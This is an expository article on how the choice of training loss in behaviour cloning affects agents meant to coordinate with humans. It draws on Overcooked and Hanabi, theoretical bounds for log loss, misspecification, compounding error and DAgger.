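# Choosing training losses for imitation learning when the goal is to coordinate with other agents or humans

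## What does it mean to imitate people in order to work with them?

Imitation learning trains an agent from records of someone's behaviour, usually because showing the behaviour is easier than writing a reward for it. Engineers have used it in driving, robotics and games. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) notes that it also offers a way to think about language models, which learn to continue text. In many of these applications the agent acts alone and succeeds if it does the task about as well as the demonstrator.

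Some agents have to act alongside a person or another agent, so the result depends on both. The standard way to train such an agent from recordings of people working together is to have it assign high probability to what those people did. But an agent that predicts people well is not necessarily one they can work with. How much better prediction improves cooperation depends partly on the training loss, the number that training minimizes.

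### Overcooked and Hanabi

Much of the evidence comes from the cooking video game Overcooked. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) simplified it to test coordination, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 papers that use it to study play with unfamiliar partners. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter, and each soup earns the team 20 points. At every step, each cook takes one of six actions (move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact" with whatever is in front). Carroll and colleagues scored games over 400 steps. In one of their kitchens the cooks mostly have to avoid bumping into each other, while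 in another neither cook can deliver a soup alone.

A *state* describes the game at one moment: where the cooks stand, what they carry, and what is in each pot. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). The *return* is the total reward over the game, so a team that delivers ten soups has a return of 200.

Overcooked is an example of a *Markov game*, a sequential decision problem in which several agents act and jointly determine the next state and the rewards. For the two-player cooperative case, Zhang and colleagues specify a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions), a reward function that both players share, a distribution over starting states and a number of steps H. If the agent follows policy π and its partner follows policy μ, their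 expected return is

$$J(\pi,\mu)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R(s_t,a_t,b_t)\right],$$

where a is the agent's action, b is the partner's, and the average runs over all the chance involved in the start, the moves and the transitions. J takes two policies. There is no such thing as the return of a cook in this game, only the return of a pair, and the same policy can be excellent with one partner and useless with another. A new partner also changes the *state distribution*, meaning how often each state occurs when the two policies play together. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, use a wider definition with any number of agents, each with its own reward function, which leaves room for agents whose interests diverge.

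Hanabi, the other common test, is a card game for two to five players who see everyone's cards except their own. Together they try to build five coloured stacks from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of a few shared tokens to give a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. A third wrong play ends the game with a score of zero.

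*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains that Hanabi players get too few hints to identify every card the team needs to play. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures the effect of this. For each card played, it computes the exact probability of failure given only the literal hints and the visible cards. Human pairs failed about 26 percentage points less often than those probabilities predict. The players came from an online community that publishes its own system of signals, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap.

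Such signals are *conventions*. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if the partners choose the same one. Zhang and colleagues use a task that consists almost entirely of choosing a convention: two agents are rewarded only when both stand on the same one of two goal squares, and either square will do. An agent that trains by *self-play*, with copies of itself as partners, will find some convention, but nothing in self-play steers it toward the one people use. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that learned to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no newcomer would guess. Much of the appeal of human recordings is that they contain human conventions.

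### Behaviour cloning and log loss

*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest way to use the recordings. It treats each recorded moment as a classification problem, with the state as input and the person's action as the correct answer, and fits a policy by ordinary supervised learning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists several losses that could do the fitting, among them squared error and hinge loss. With a short menu of actions, as in Overcooked, the usual choice is *log loss*, also known as cross-entropy: the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the action actually taken. For N recorded decisions,

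$$L(\pi)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_i\mid s_i).$$

With natural logarithms, the loss on a single decision is 0.69 if the policy gave the observed action a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. Spreading the probability evenly over Overcooked's six actions gives a loss of 1.79 every time. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the observed action approaches zero. But the training loss is an average over decisions, so one very bad prediction may barely change it. If a policy gives the observed action a probability of 0.5 on each of a hundred decisions, and one of those probabilities then falls to 0.01, the average rises only from 0.69 to 0.73.

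The formula omits the reward function R and the partner's policy μ. Without R, walking the long way round an empty kitchen and blocking the only path to the serving counter differ only in their probabilities. Carroll and colleagues split each recorded game into two single-player records before cloning, so the other cook remained only as part of the state, and the states were those that two people had reached together. When the clone plays, its own moves and its new partner's moves determine which states come up. *Closed-loop performance* is how well a policy does when its actions affect the states it meets next, as opposed to how well it predicts recorded actions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that low imitation error does not guarantee closed-loop success, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that the policy meets. Foster and colleagues prove guarantees for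 log loss, but for a single learner and mainly when the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy.

### The loss, the goal and the measure

Three quantities are easy to confuse here. The *training loss* is what the optimiser lowers. The *goal* is the team's return J(π, μ) with a partner μ that the agent has not met, often a person. An *evaluation measure* is something researchers can feasibly compute in place of the goal, and there are many. Zhang and colleagues report four: scores in *cross-play*, where an agent plays with partners it was not trained with (in their case, agents from separate training runs), scores with a cloned model of a human, scores with 73 recruited participants, and the participants' questionnaire answers.

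Cross-entropy adds to the confusion because it can serve as both a training loss and an evaluation measure. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) presents a Hanabi benchmark that scores each agent on the points it earns with human-like partners and, separately, on its cross-entropy when predicting real players' moves. In the two-player game, a plain clone trained on fewer than 2,000 games had a cross-entropy of 0.86 and earned an average of 2.12 points out of 25. An agent trained by off-belief learning, which uses no human data, predicted people worse, with a cross-entropy of 1.33, but earned an average of 21.04 points. The small dataset and Hanabi's rule that three mistakes wipe out the score both hurt the clone badly, so the size of the gap should not be generalized to other tasks. The two agents still rank in opposite order on the two measures,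 which shows that the measures capture different things.

The metric used to choose which clone to keep can differ from the training loss, so a report that mentions only the loss can leave out how the policy was selected. When Dizdarević and colleagues made the human-like partners for this benchmark, they trained clones with cross-entropy but kept the version that scored best over 5,000 games of self-play. For the clone they entered as a competitor, they picked the training run with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out data.

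### Three uses of a cloned policy

The right training loss depends on how the clone will be used. Carroll and colleagues used clones in three ways in one study. They split their recordings of human pairs into two sets and trained a separate clone on each. One clone served as a teammate and as a practice partner for another agent, and the other stood in for people in the tests.

When the clone is used **as the teammate**, it plays beside the person. Its mistakes lower the team's return, including the human mistakes it has learned to copy. If people in some state take a wrong turn one time in ten, the policy with the lowest log loss gives that turn a probability of 0.1. This policy imitates people accurately but helps the team slightly less than one that never takes the wrong turn.

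**As a practice partner,** the clone is a *human model*, a learned policy that stands in for a person while another agent trains or plans. Only the other agent works with the person. Usually, the clone is placed in the simulated game and held fixed while reinforcement learning finds a *best response*, the policy that gets the highest reward with that partner. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call this "behavioral cloning play". The danger is that the learning agent finds states where the clone behaves unlike any person and builds its strategy on them, a weakness that Carroll and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to exploit. They also suggest training with a population of human models, which "need not even be accurate" as long as together they cover the range of human behaviour. If they are right, the best loss for a practice partner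 might favour covering that range over predicting people accurately.

The same arrangement is now used to train language-model assistants, with a simulated user as the practice partner. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant with different simulators and then tested them with 283 people. The copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages, which amounts to behaviour cloning with text as the action, won 58 per cent of comparisons against the original assistant. The copy trained with a language model prompted to play a user won about 51 per cent, no better than chance. This supports using human data to build the practice partner, but the experiment did not vary the loss, so it does not show how best to fit that data.

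**A clone that stands in for people in tests** is called a *human proxy*. Trials with people are slow and expensive, and Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, observe that researchers increasingly use clones instead. A proxy should reproduce human errors and habits, because otherwise an agent that can work only with an idealized human would pass the test. Fukushima and Puphal checked which Hanabi conventions survive cloning. On the most common one, playing the newest card straight after a colour hint, their clone of human play beat the literal prediction by 60 percentage points, about as much as the strong artificial agents in the comparison. On a rare one, where a colour hint to one card tells the partner to play a different card, people beat the literal prediction by 61 points, but the clone did not beat it at all.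 They had only 1,700 human games to train on, and their clones of artificial players became more faithful with more data, so a larger dataset might let the human clone learn the rare conventions. With that little data, however, tests against the clone would be misleading for any agent that uses those conventions.

These uses therefore require different things from an imitation model. Leaving out a human blunder makes the model a better teammate but a worse proxy for people. An odd habit that is harmless in a teammate may be what a best-response learner learns to exploit. Log loss does not distinguish between these uses, and it would be a coincidence if it were the best choice for all of them.

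### Why a wrong expectation costs more in cooperation

Self-play without any human data produced very strong agents for chess and Go, but a partner's actual behaviour matters a great deal when the goal is to coordinate. Carroll and colleagues explain why with two small game trees. In both, the agent moves left or right, then the human does the same, and the game ends.

In the competitive tree, the human wants the agent's score to be low. The agent assumes the human will play perfectly, so it goes right, where perfect play would hold it to 3 points. The human makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the common-payoff tree, both players want their shared score to be high. The agent again assumes the human will play perfectly, so it goes left, where the best reply would earn 8 points. The human makes a mistake again, and the pair gets 1, the worst outcome on the tree.

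In general, an agent that plans against a perfect opponent works out the lowest score the opponent could force after each possible move, then picks the move where that score is highest. Whatever the opponent does, the agent will score at least that much. An agent that plans with a perfect partner works out the highest score the partner could help it reach, so a real partner can only match that score or fall short of it. Bard and colleagues make a similar point about equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no player gains by changing alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player can take its part from any equilibrium and keep a worst-case guarantee. In Hanabi, by contrast, the value of a policy depends on what the teammates do.

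In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person in a kitchen stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. The best plan is for the person to fill the pot and the agent to deliver the soup, but the person reaches for a dish instead. An agent that assumes perfect play keeps heading for its own dish, so nobody fetches the onion. Planning for the worst possible partner helps little, because in a kitchen where neither cook can deliver soup alone, every plan scores zero with that partner.

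The agent needs a fair idea of what this partner will do, and a cloned human model is one way to get it. Errors in the model then matter when they change the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent in the common-payoff game can turn right for a certain 4 points. Turning left earns 8 if the person replies well and 1 if not, so it is better on average when the chance of a good reply is above 3/7, or about 0.43. If the true chance is 0.9 and the model's estimate is 0.6, the agent still correctly turns left, and the team loses no points from the error. If the true chance is 0.4 and the estimate is 0.5, the agent wrongly turns left, and the team averages 3.8 points instead of 4. Yet the first error raises the model's expected log loss by 0.23, and the second raises it by only 0.02.

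## Why is log loss the usual choice, and when is it enough?

In the example just given, the error that did not affect the team's score raised the log loss far more than the error that lost it points. This mismatch matters less when a low enough log loss guarantees a good return, but models of people seldom meet the conditions for that guarantee.

### Maximum likelihood

Take one recorded game τ, a sequence of states and actions that lasts H steps. If policy π is acting, the probability of that game is a product of the chance of the starting state, the chance of each action and the chance of each next state. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

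$$\log P^{\pi}(\tau)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h)+\text{terms for the start and the transitions}.$$

The policy affects only the first sum, which is minus the total log loss on that game. The policy with the lowest log loss therefore gives the entire recorded games the highest probability. Statisticians call choosing a policy this way *maximum likelihood*. It requires no knowledge of how the kitchen works, because the transition terms are the same for every policy.

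Suppose that a cook in some state goes left nine times in ten and right otherwise. A policy that gives "left" a probability of 0.9 has an expected log loss of 0.325. At 0.8 the loss is 0.362, and at 0.99 it is 0.470. The true probability always gives the minimum. What remains at the minimum reflects the cook's own unpredictability, and the excess above it is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the cook's behaviour p to the policy's prediction q:

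$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

For whole games, too, minimizing expected log loss is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the demonstrator's distribution over games to the policy's (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026, *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*). That divergence is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits.

Log loss and squared error on the predicted probabilities both have their minimum at the true policy. Log loss has the advantage that its sum over the decisions in a game is the negative log probability the model assigns to the whole sequence of actions. This matters because the return depends on the whole game.

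### From likelihood to return

KL divergence is an awkward yardstick for return because it has no upper limit, while the return of a game usually does. If people open a game in some way once in 10,000 games and the policy gives that opening a probability of zero, the KL divergence is infinite. The *squared Hellinger distance* is less extreme:

$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_\tau\left(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2.$$

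It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no game in common. The missing opening adds about 0.0001 to it.

Foster and colleagues use this distance to get from log loss to return. Let Π be the set of policies that the learner can represent, for now a finite set with |Π| members, and assume that the demonstrator's policy π* is one of them. If training minimizes log loss on n independent games, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learned policy π̂ satisfies

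$$D_H^2\left(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}\right)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

This is a standard fact about maximum likelihood, applied to whole games. The game length H does not appear on the right-hand side, so 400-step games need no more recordings than 40-step games. If the total reward of a game lies between 0 and R, the expected returns of the two policies differ by at most R times the Hellinger distance, which is the square root of the quantity above.

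With a million policies, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 recorded games, the logarithm is 16.8, the squared distance is at most 0.0034 and the distance is at most 0.058. In a kitchen where a pair can earn at most 200 points, the clone would lose at most 11.6 points on average, a little over half the value of one soup.

A million policies is a small set, though, since twenty yes-or-no choices can distinguish that many. With a thousand such choices, the same 10,000 games give a bound of 0.37 on the distance, which would allow a loss of 75 points. Neural networks have infinitely many settings, so the theory replaces |Π| with a measure of how many distinguishable policies the network can express.

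The bound is tighter for a deterministic demonstrator, one who always takes the same action in a given state. Foster and colleagues prove that the lost return is then at most 4R times the *squared* Hellinger distance, or 2.7 points in the kitchen above. Their proof bounds the chance that the learner and the demonstrator disagree at least once in a game. This chance is the same whichever of them is playing, because they pass through the same states until they first disagree. It is at most four times the squared distance, and a game with a disagreement lowers the return by at most R.

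Human demonstrators vary their actions, so the weaker guarantee applies when imitating them. Its main term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many games instead of twice as many. Foster and colleagues show that no imitation method can avoid this in general. But the size of that term depends on how much the demonstrator's random choices change the expected return. If a cook varies mainly between equally quick routes, the bound is close to the one for a deterministic demonstrator.

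### The older analysis

Theorists used to expect cloning to get much worse in long games, a view that goes back to work by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell in 2010. The standard argument uses *indicator loss*, the share of decisions on which the policy's action differs from the recorded one. The argument bounds this error rate by roughly log(|Π|/δ)/n, then multiplies by H, because an error can happen at any step, and by R, because one error may spoil the rest of the game. In the worked case with 400 steps, the bound is about 0.67R, or 134 of the 200 points, before constants. If every step can earn reward, R also grows with H, so the bound grows with the square of the game's length.

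The advantage of log loss is narrower than this comparison suggests. Foster and colleagues also prove a bound without H for indicator loss, if the demonstrator and all candidate policies are deterministic and training fits the data perfectly. Log loss still has an advantage when demonstrators are random. They also argue that log loss is less sensitive to imperfect training. If training stops ε short of the lowest achievable loss, the drop in performance can be RHε with indicator loss but only about Rε with log loss. However, their ε is an average per decision for indicator loss and a total per game for log loss, so at least some of that difference comes from the units.

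A better argument for log loss is that its guarantee is hard to improve on. Foster and colleagues prove that, when a policy uses the same parameters at every time step, no imitation method has a better guarantee that holds for all sets of policies. This includes methods that can ask the demonstrator what to do in states the learner has reached.

Log loss also penalizes a policy for ruling out things that people do, which should help when the clone is a practice partner or a human proxy. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) studies a related property in language models. It measures how often a response drawn from the data is at least N times less probable under the model than under the process that produced the data. The paper proves that when the model can represent that process, maximum likelihood keeps these near-omissions uncommon, even for long sequences with a large KL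 divergence. In its experiments on a graph reasoning task, however, near-omissions sometimes became more common during training while the KL divergence kept falling, so the checkpoint with the lowest log loss did not always have the fewest near-omissions.

### What the guarantee assumes

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction about game length on Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure walks by controlling its joints, and on the Atari shooting game Beamrider. They trained expert networks by reinforcement learning, then used log loss to train new networks of the same design on the experts' demonstrations. They varied the game length from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards to keep the expert's average the same. In Walker2d, the gap between the new networks and the expert hardly changed with length. In Beamrider, it shrank slightly, perhaps because longer games contain more decisions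 to learn from.

On Walker2d and a simple driving task, squared error did about as well as log loss, so these experiments support the claim about length better than the choice of log loss. In a third task, closing brackets in the right order, the gap did grow with length. Longer bracket sequences need a more complex policy, which corresponds to a larger Π in the theory.

The learner in these tests had the same architecture as the expert, so it could represent the expert's policy exactly. Researchers can't ensure such a match when the demonstrators are human.

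The guarantee also needs the policy to use the same parameters at every step. If the learner instead chooses separately among a million policies at each of 400 steps, log|Π| is about 5,500. With 10,000 games, the guarantee then bounds the squared distance only by 1.1, and the maximum possible is 2.

Finally, the test environment must be the same as in the recordings, and for a team, the environment includes the partner. If the partner follows a fixed policy μ, we can treat its moves as part of the transitions, so the theorem applies to J(π, μ). It does not bound J(π, μ′) for a different partner μ′, who may lead the game into states that rarely appear in the recordings.

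Even when all this holds, the clone copies the demonstrator's slips, and it can be very hard to learn to avoid them from recordings alone. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a demonstrator whose intended action is replaced by noise with probability η at each step of an H-step game. To match the demonstrator's intended play, a learner that has only recordings may need a number of games proportional to (1 − η)^−(H+2), even if it knows the noise exactly. In a 400-step game, a slip rate of 1 per cent multiplies the data requirement by 57, and a rate of 5 per cent by about 900 million. This is a worst case, and many slips in a kitchen are easy to correct. If the learner can ask the noisy demonstrator about states it reaches itself, the requirement grows only with the square of H.

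### When no available policy matches the demonstrator

*Misspecification* means that the learner cannot represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. Even the data format can cause this kind of mismatch. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) points out that rounding continuous actions to a fixed set of values adds an error that more data cannot remove.

Since some error is then unavoidable, a reasonable test is how much worse the learned policy is than the best one available. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, express this with a factor C:

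$$D_H^2\left(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}\right)\le C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_H^2\left(P^{\pi},P^{\pi^*}\right)+\text{an error that vanishes with more data}.$$

If C is close to 1, training finds nearly the best available policy. For log loss, they prove that C can grow in proportion to H log W, where W is the maximum ratio of an action's probability under the demonstrator to its probability under any candidate policy. For example, if every candidate gives every action a probability of at least 0.01, W is at most 100.

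One of their constructions, with example numbers filled in, shows how this happens. Suppose games last 400 steps and can open in three ways, and the learner can represent only two policies. Both are perfect in the most common opening. Policy A fails only in an opening that occurs once in 10,000 games, where it gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.01 at every step. Policy B is perfect in that rare opening, but in the third, which occurs in 18 per cent of games, it gets the first action wrong one time in five.

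| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which the policy goes wrong | 0.01% | 3.7% |
| Expected log loss per game | 0.18 | 0.04 |

With enough data, minimizing log loss selects B. Oddly, a dataset too small to include the rare opening would have led to A.

The mismatch arises because log loss accumulates over the H steps of a game, while the Hellinger distance does not. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* that a situation occurring in a fraction ϱ of games adds at most 2ϱ to the squared Hellinger distance but can add an amount proportional to ϱH to the log loss. In their example, a single parameter must serve both a common and a rare situation. Minimizing log loss fits the rare situation, which makes the fit to the common one worse. The squared distance ends up about H times the best achievable, even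 with infinite data and perfect optimization.

If candidate policies may give probabilities near zero, W and C have no upper limit. As policy A's probability of 0.01 shrinks toward zero, its log loss grows without bound, and training would select worse and worse policies over it. Yet A still fails in only one game in 10,000, so it loses at most R/10,000 on average, as long as the opening stays that rare.

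Xu and colleagues dispute that log loss is at fault here. They call the growth with H an artefact of the Hellinger distance and prove that C can be arbitrarily close to 1 if KL divergence is the measure throughout, though the number of games needed then grows with H instead. Their result fits the example, where log loss selects the policy with the lower KL divergence, but that policy goes wrong about 370 times as often. A team can lose at most one game's reward per game, so the Hellinger distance is the more relevant measure for teamwork.

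The distance can still be too pessimistic because it accounts for every possible reward function. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unnecessary when the reward has a known structure. In Overcooked, for example, the designers know the reward exactly.

### Repairs and their cost

Switching to another per-step loss does not restore a general guarantee. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that fits the steps one after another has a C at least proportional to H in the worst case, even with unlimited data. When each step has its own parameters, this result covers every loss that is a sum of per-step terms. It is less clear how much the theorem matters in practice, because most neural policies share parameters over time and the best available policy in the proof has an error of only 2^−H, which is negligible in a 400-step game even when multiplied by 400. Another per-step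 loss might still do better than log loss on real data.

*Smoothing* deals with the near-zero probabilities. It replaces the loss on each decision with

$$-\log\left((1-\lambda)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\,\pi^*(a\mid s)\right),$$

where λ is tiny, 1/(H²n) in the theorem. Mixing in a little of the demonstrator's own probability limits how badly a candidate can score. For 10,000 games of 400 steps, the loss on a decision can exceed the demonstrator's by at most about 21. C becomes finite, though it still grows with H.

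This formula requires the demonstrator's probability for each recorded action, so it works when the demonstrator is itself a model, such as a large network being copied into a smaller one. For recordings of people, which contain only the actions, a practical substitute is to give every action a minimum probability, which also keeps W finite.

The *ρ-estimator*, which Rohatgi and colleagues take from the statistics literature, avoids the growth with H altogether. It compares candidates in pairs. If a recorded game is x times as probable under a candidate as under a rival, the candidate's score on that game is

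$$\tau(x)=\frac{1-\sqrt{x}}{1+\sqrt{x}},$$

where lower is better. The method selects the candidate whose total score against its toughest rival is lowest. Because each score lies between −1 and 1, no single game can dominate. When policy A meets policy B, the rare opening adds at most 0.0001 to A's average score and the 18 per cent opening subtracts 0.010, so the method selects A.

The ρ-estimator is hard to optimize because training must search for a policy and its strongest competitor at once. Each score also depends on a product over the whole game, so the objective does not split into separate decisions as log loss does. Rohatgi and colleagues consider the estimator impractical for training, but using it to compare a few trained policies takes little compute. They propose training several clones with log loss on separate parts of the data and using the ρ-estimator to choose among them.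 This makes the guarantee more reliable but does not remove the factor H.

They left open whether an efficient algorithm could do better than growth in proportion to H. In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues gave one that does, for a simple family of models with two possible actions at each step. It reduces the factor to about √H (20 for 400 steps), or to the number of parameters if that is smaller. They also proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient method that returns a model from the same family can improve on √H in general. Neither result covers a neural policy with Overcooked's six actions.

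### Why models of people are misspecified

Misspecification often arises because the demonstrator acts on the whole history while the learned policy has only the current state, as Rohatgi and colleagues mention. Sriraman and colleagues add that a human demonstrator may perceive more than a robot does. Both are likely in team play, because people remember what their partner did a minute ago and may be following a plan that no recorded variable captures. Recordings also tend to come from many people with different habits, and cloning usually fits one policy to all of them.

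Suppose two cooks in a game meet at a narrow passage five times. Half of all people always give way and the other half always go first, and nothing in the state shows which kind of person is playing. Among policies that see only the state, the one with the lowest log loss gives way with probability 0.5 at each meeting. This policy makes the same choice at all five meetings in only one game in 16, whereas every person does so in every game.

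In these meetings alone, the clone's squared Hellinger distance from human play is 1.5, out of a maximum of 2. A policy that always gives way is much closer, at 0.59, but its log loss is infinite because half of the people go first. This policy would also be easier to work with than the clone, since a partner can learn to walk ahead of someone who always gives way but can't settle into any arrangement with someone who chooses at random. But it would be a poor human proxy because it leaves out the half of the population that goes first.

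The better fix here is to change what the policy can represent. If the policy keeps a memory of the first meeting, it can reproduce both kinds of people. Ordinary log loss would then train it correctly, with an expected loss of 0.69 at the first meeting and zero at each of the other four.

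## How can errors in rare situations ruin a team's result?

A situation can be rare among the recorded decisions and still come up in almost every game. If it accounts for 1 per cent of steps, a 400-step game has about four such moments, and more than 98 per cent of games have at least one. The average log loss gives each of these moments the same weight as any other decision, even though a mistake in one may have no effect on the team's result or may ruin the rest of the game.

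### Two clones at a doorway

Suppose a narrow doorway divides a kitchen. On 1 per cent of steps, a cook meets its partner there and either gives way or pushes ahead. People give way with probability 0.9. If the cook pushes ahead, the two jam in the doorway, the team produces nothing more, and recording stops. On all other steps, people also choose between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, but both actions are equally good.

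Clone A copies people perfectly except at the doorway, where it gives way with probability 0.1. Clone B is slightly wrong in every state, because it predicts 0.8 and 0.2 where people act 0.9 and 0.1. If h is the chance of a jam at each step, the expected number of productive steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{400}(1-h)^{t-1}=\frac{1-(1-h)^{400}}{h}.$$

| | Probability of giving way | Excess log loss per step | Chance of a jam per step | Productive steps |
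|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.9 | 0 | 0.001 | 330 |
| Clone A | 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 108 |
| Clone B | 0.8 | 0.037 | 0.002 | 276 |

Clone A has half the excess log loss of clone B, but its team gets less than half as much done. More data would not change the ranking by log loss, because these are expected losses. A somewhat busier doorway would not change it either. If meetings took up 2 per cent of steps, A's excess would be 0.035, still below B's, while A's team would get 56 productive steps and B's would get 200. This is consistent with the horizon-independent guarantee for log loss, because A's excess adds up to 5.8 over an average human game and the guarantee gives no useful bound once the total exceeds 2.

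A hundred recorded games would contain about 330 doorway meetings, enough for a flexible clone to learn that people give way there. But suppose the clone's input does not distinguish the doorway from an ordinary corridor, where people walk on nine times in ten. Most of the examples come from the corridor, so the clone with the lowest log loss, which is clone A, also walks on at the doorway with a probability close to 0.9.

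### The cost of each error

The *performance difference lemma* gives the exact cost of such errors. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, credit it to work by Howard in 1960 and to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Hold the partner fixed, so that the return J(π) depends only on the agent's policy. Let Q*(s, a) at step t be the expected reward from then on if the agent takes action a in state s and the demonstrator plays all the later steps. Then

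$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_t^{\pi}}\left[\sum_a\big(\pi^*(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\,Q^{*}_t(s,a)\right],$$

where the average runs over the states that the *learner* reaches at step t.

In the proof from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), the learner plays the first part of a game and the demonstrator finishes it. The return is J(π*) if the demonstrator takes over at once and J(π) if it never does. Moving the handover one step later changes who acts at a single step, in a state that the learner's play has produced, and the demonstrator still finishes the game. Each move therefore contributes one term of the sum.

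In the doorway game, the two actions have the same Q* everywhere except at the doorway, so clone B's errors elsewhere don't add to the gap between its team and people. Clone A's team has 1.08 meetings on average before it jams or time runs out. At each meeting, the clone's probability of pushing ahead is 0.8 higher than a person's, and a jam loses about 256 steps that people would still have got. Multiplying these numbers gives the gap of 222 steps between A's team and people. For clone B, 2.76 meetings, an extra probability of 0.1 and an average loss of 197 steps per jam give a gap of 54.

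Unlike this sum, log loss averages over the states that people reached and has no term corresponding to Q*. Cost-weighted losses are meant to add such a term.

Training directly on the return can also neglect rare situations. Kakade and Langford point out that the return hardly changes when the policy improves in states it seldom visits, even if a much better result depends on those improvements. In their two-state example, learning in one state cut the share of time spent in the other from one in five to as little as one in ten million, and progress stalled. They propose starting some practice runs from a more even spread of states.

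### From a small error rate to a lost game

The lemma also holds with the two policies' roles exchanged. The average then runs over the states that the *demonstrator* reaches, and Q is the expected reward when the learner plays on after the action:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_t^{\pi^*}}\left[\sum_a\big(\pi^*(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\,Q^{\pi}_t(s,a)\right].$$

This version suits recordings, because they can be used to measure how often the learner errs in the demonstrator's states. If that error rate, averaged over steps, is ε and each step earns between 0 and 1, an error can lose at most H, the maximum reward for a game of H steps. The total loss is therefore at most εH², the quadratic bound of the older analysis. In a 400-step game, an error rate of 0.25 per cent, or one error per game on average, is enough for the bound to allow the loss of the entire reward.

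The pessimism arises because one error may take the learner to states where it errs more often, which can lead to still more errors. This is known as *compounding error*. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which each prediction takes the previous output as its input. A model that errs once in 1,000 predictions when that input is correct can make more than 60 mistakes in a sequence of 400 when it uses its own outputs. If every input were correct, the expected number would be 0.4.

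*Recoverability* limits the damage. It is a bound u on how much one wrong action costs if the demonstrator takes over afterwards:

$$u=\max_{s,a,t}\left[Q^{*}_t\big(s,\pi^*(s)\big)-Q^{*}_t(s,a)\right].$$

At the doorway, u is about 300 steps. If a person could clear a jam in five steps, u would be 5. In the first version of the lemma, where the demonstrator finishes the game, each error loses at most u steps if the demonstrator is deterministic. The total loss is then at most uHε, which has one fewer factor of H than the earlier bound. With u = 5 and an error rate of 0.25 per cent, the loss over 400 steps is at most 5 steps instead of 400.

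*Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) relies on errors being recoverable, since a good next attempt at a program can make up for a bad one. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes the opposite case, a "branchy" task, in which even perfect play helps little once the agent has taken a low-reward path.

In the better bound, however, ε is the error rate in the states that the learner reaches, which recordings of people do not measure.

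### Asking the demonstrator

*DAgger* (dataset aggregation) obtains the missing labels. Ross and colleagues train a clone on ordinary demonstrations, let it act, record the states it reaches, and ask the demonstrator what to do in each. They add the answers to the dataset, retrain on the whole dataset, and repeat. In early rounds the demonstrator may take some of the actions, so that a poor clone does not fill the dataset with states a better one would never reach. At the end they keep the policy that does best in validation.

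Each round of DAgger trains the best policy for all the data so far. Over many rounds, the clone's error in its own states gets close to ε_N, the lowest average error that any single policy could have on the states from all the rounds. The loss in return is then at most about uHε_N plus a constant. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game, where a person labeled the steering, and in Super Mario Bros., where a planning program labeled the moves. It did better than earlier methods in both.

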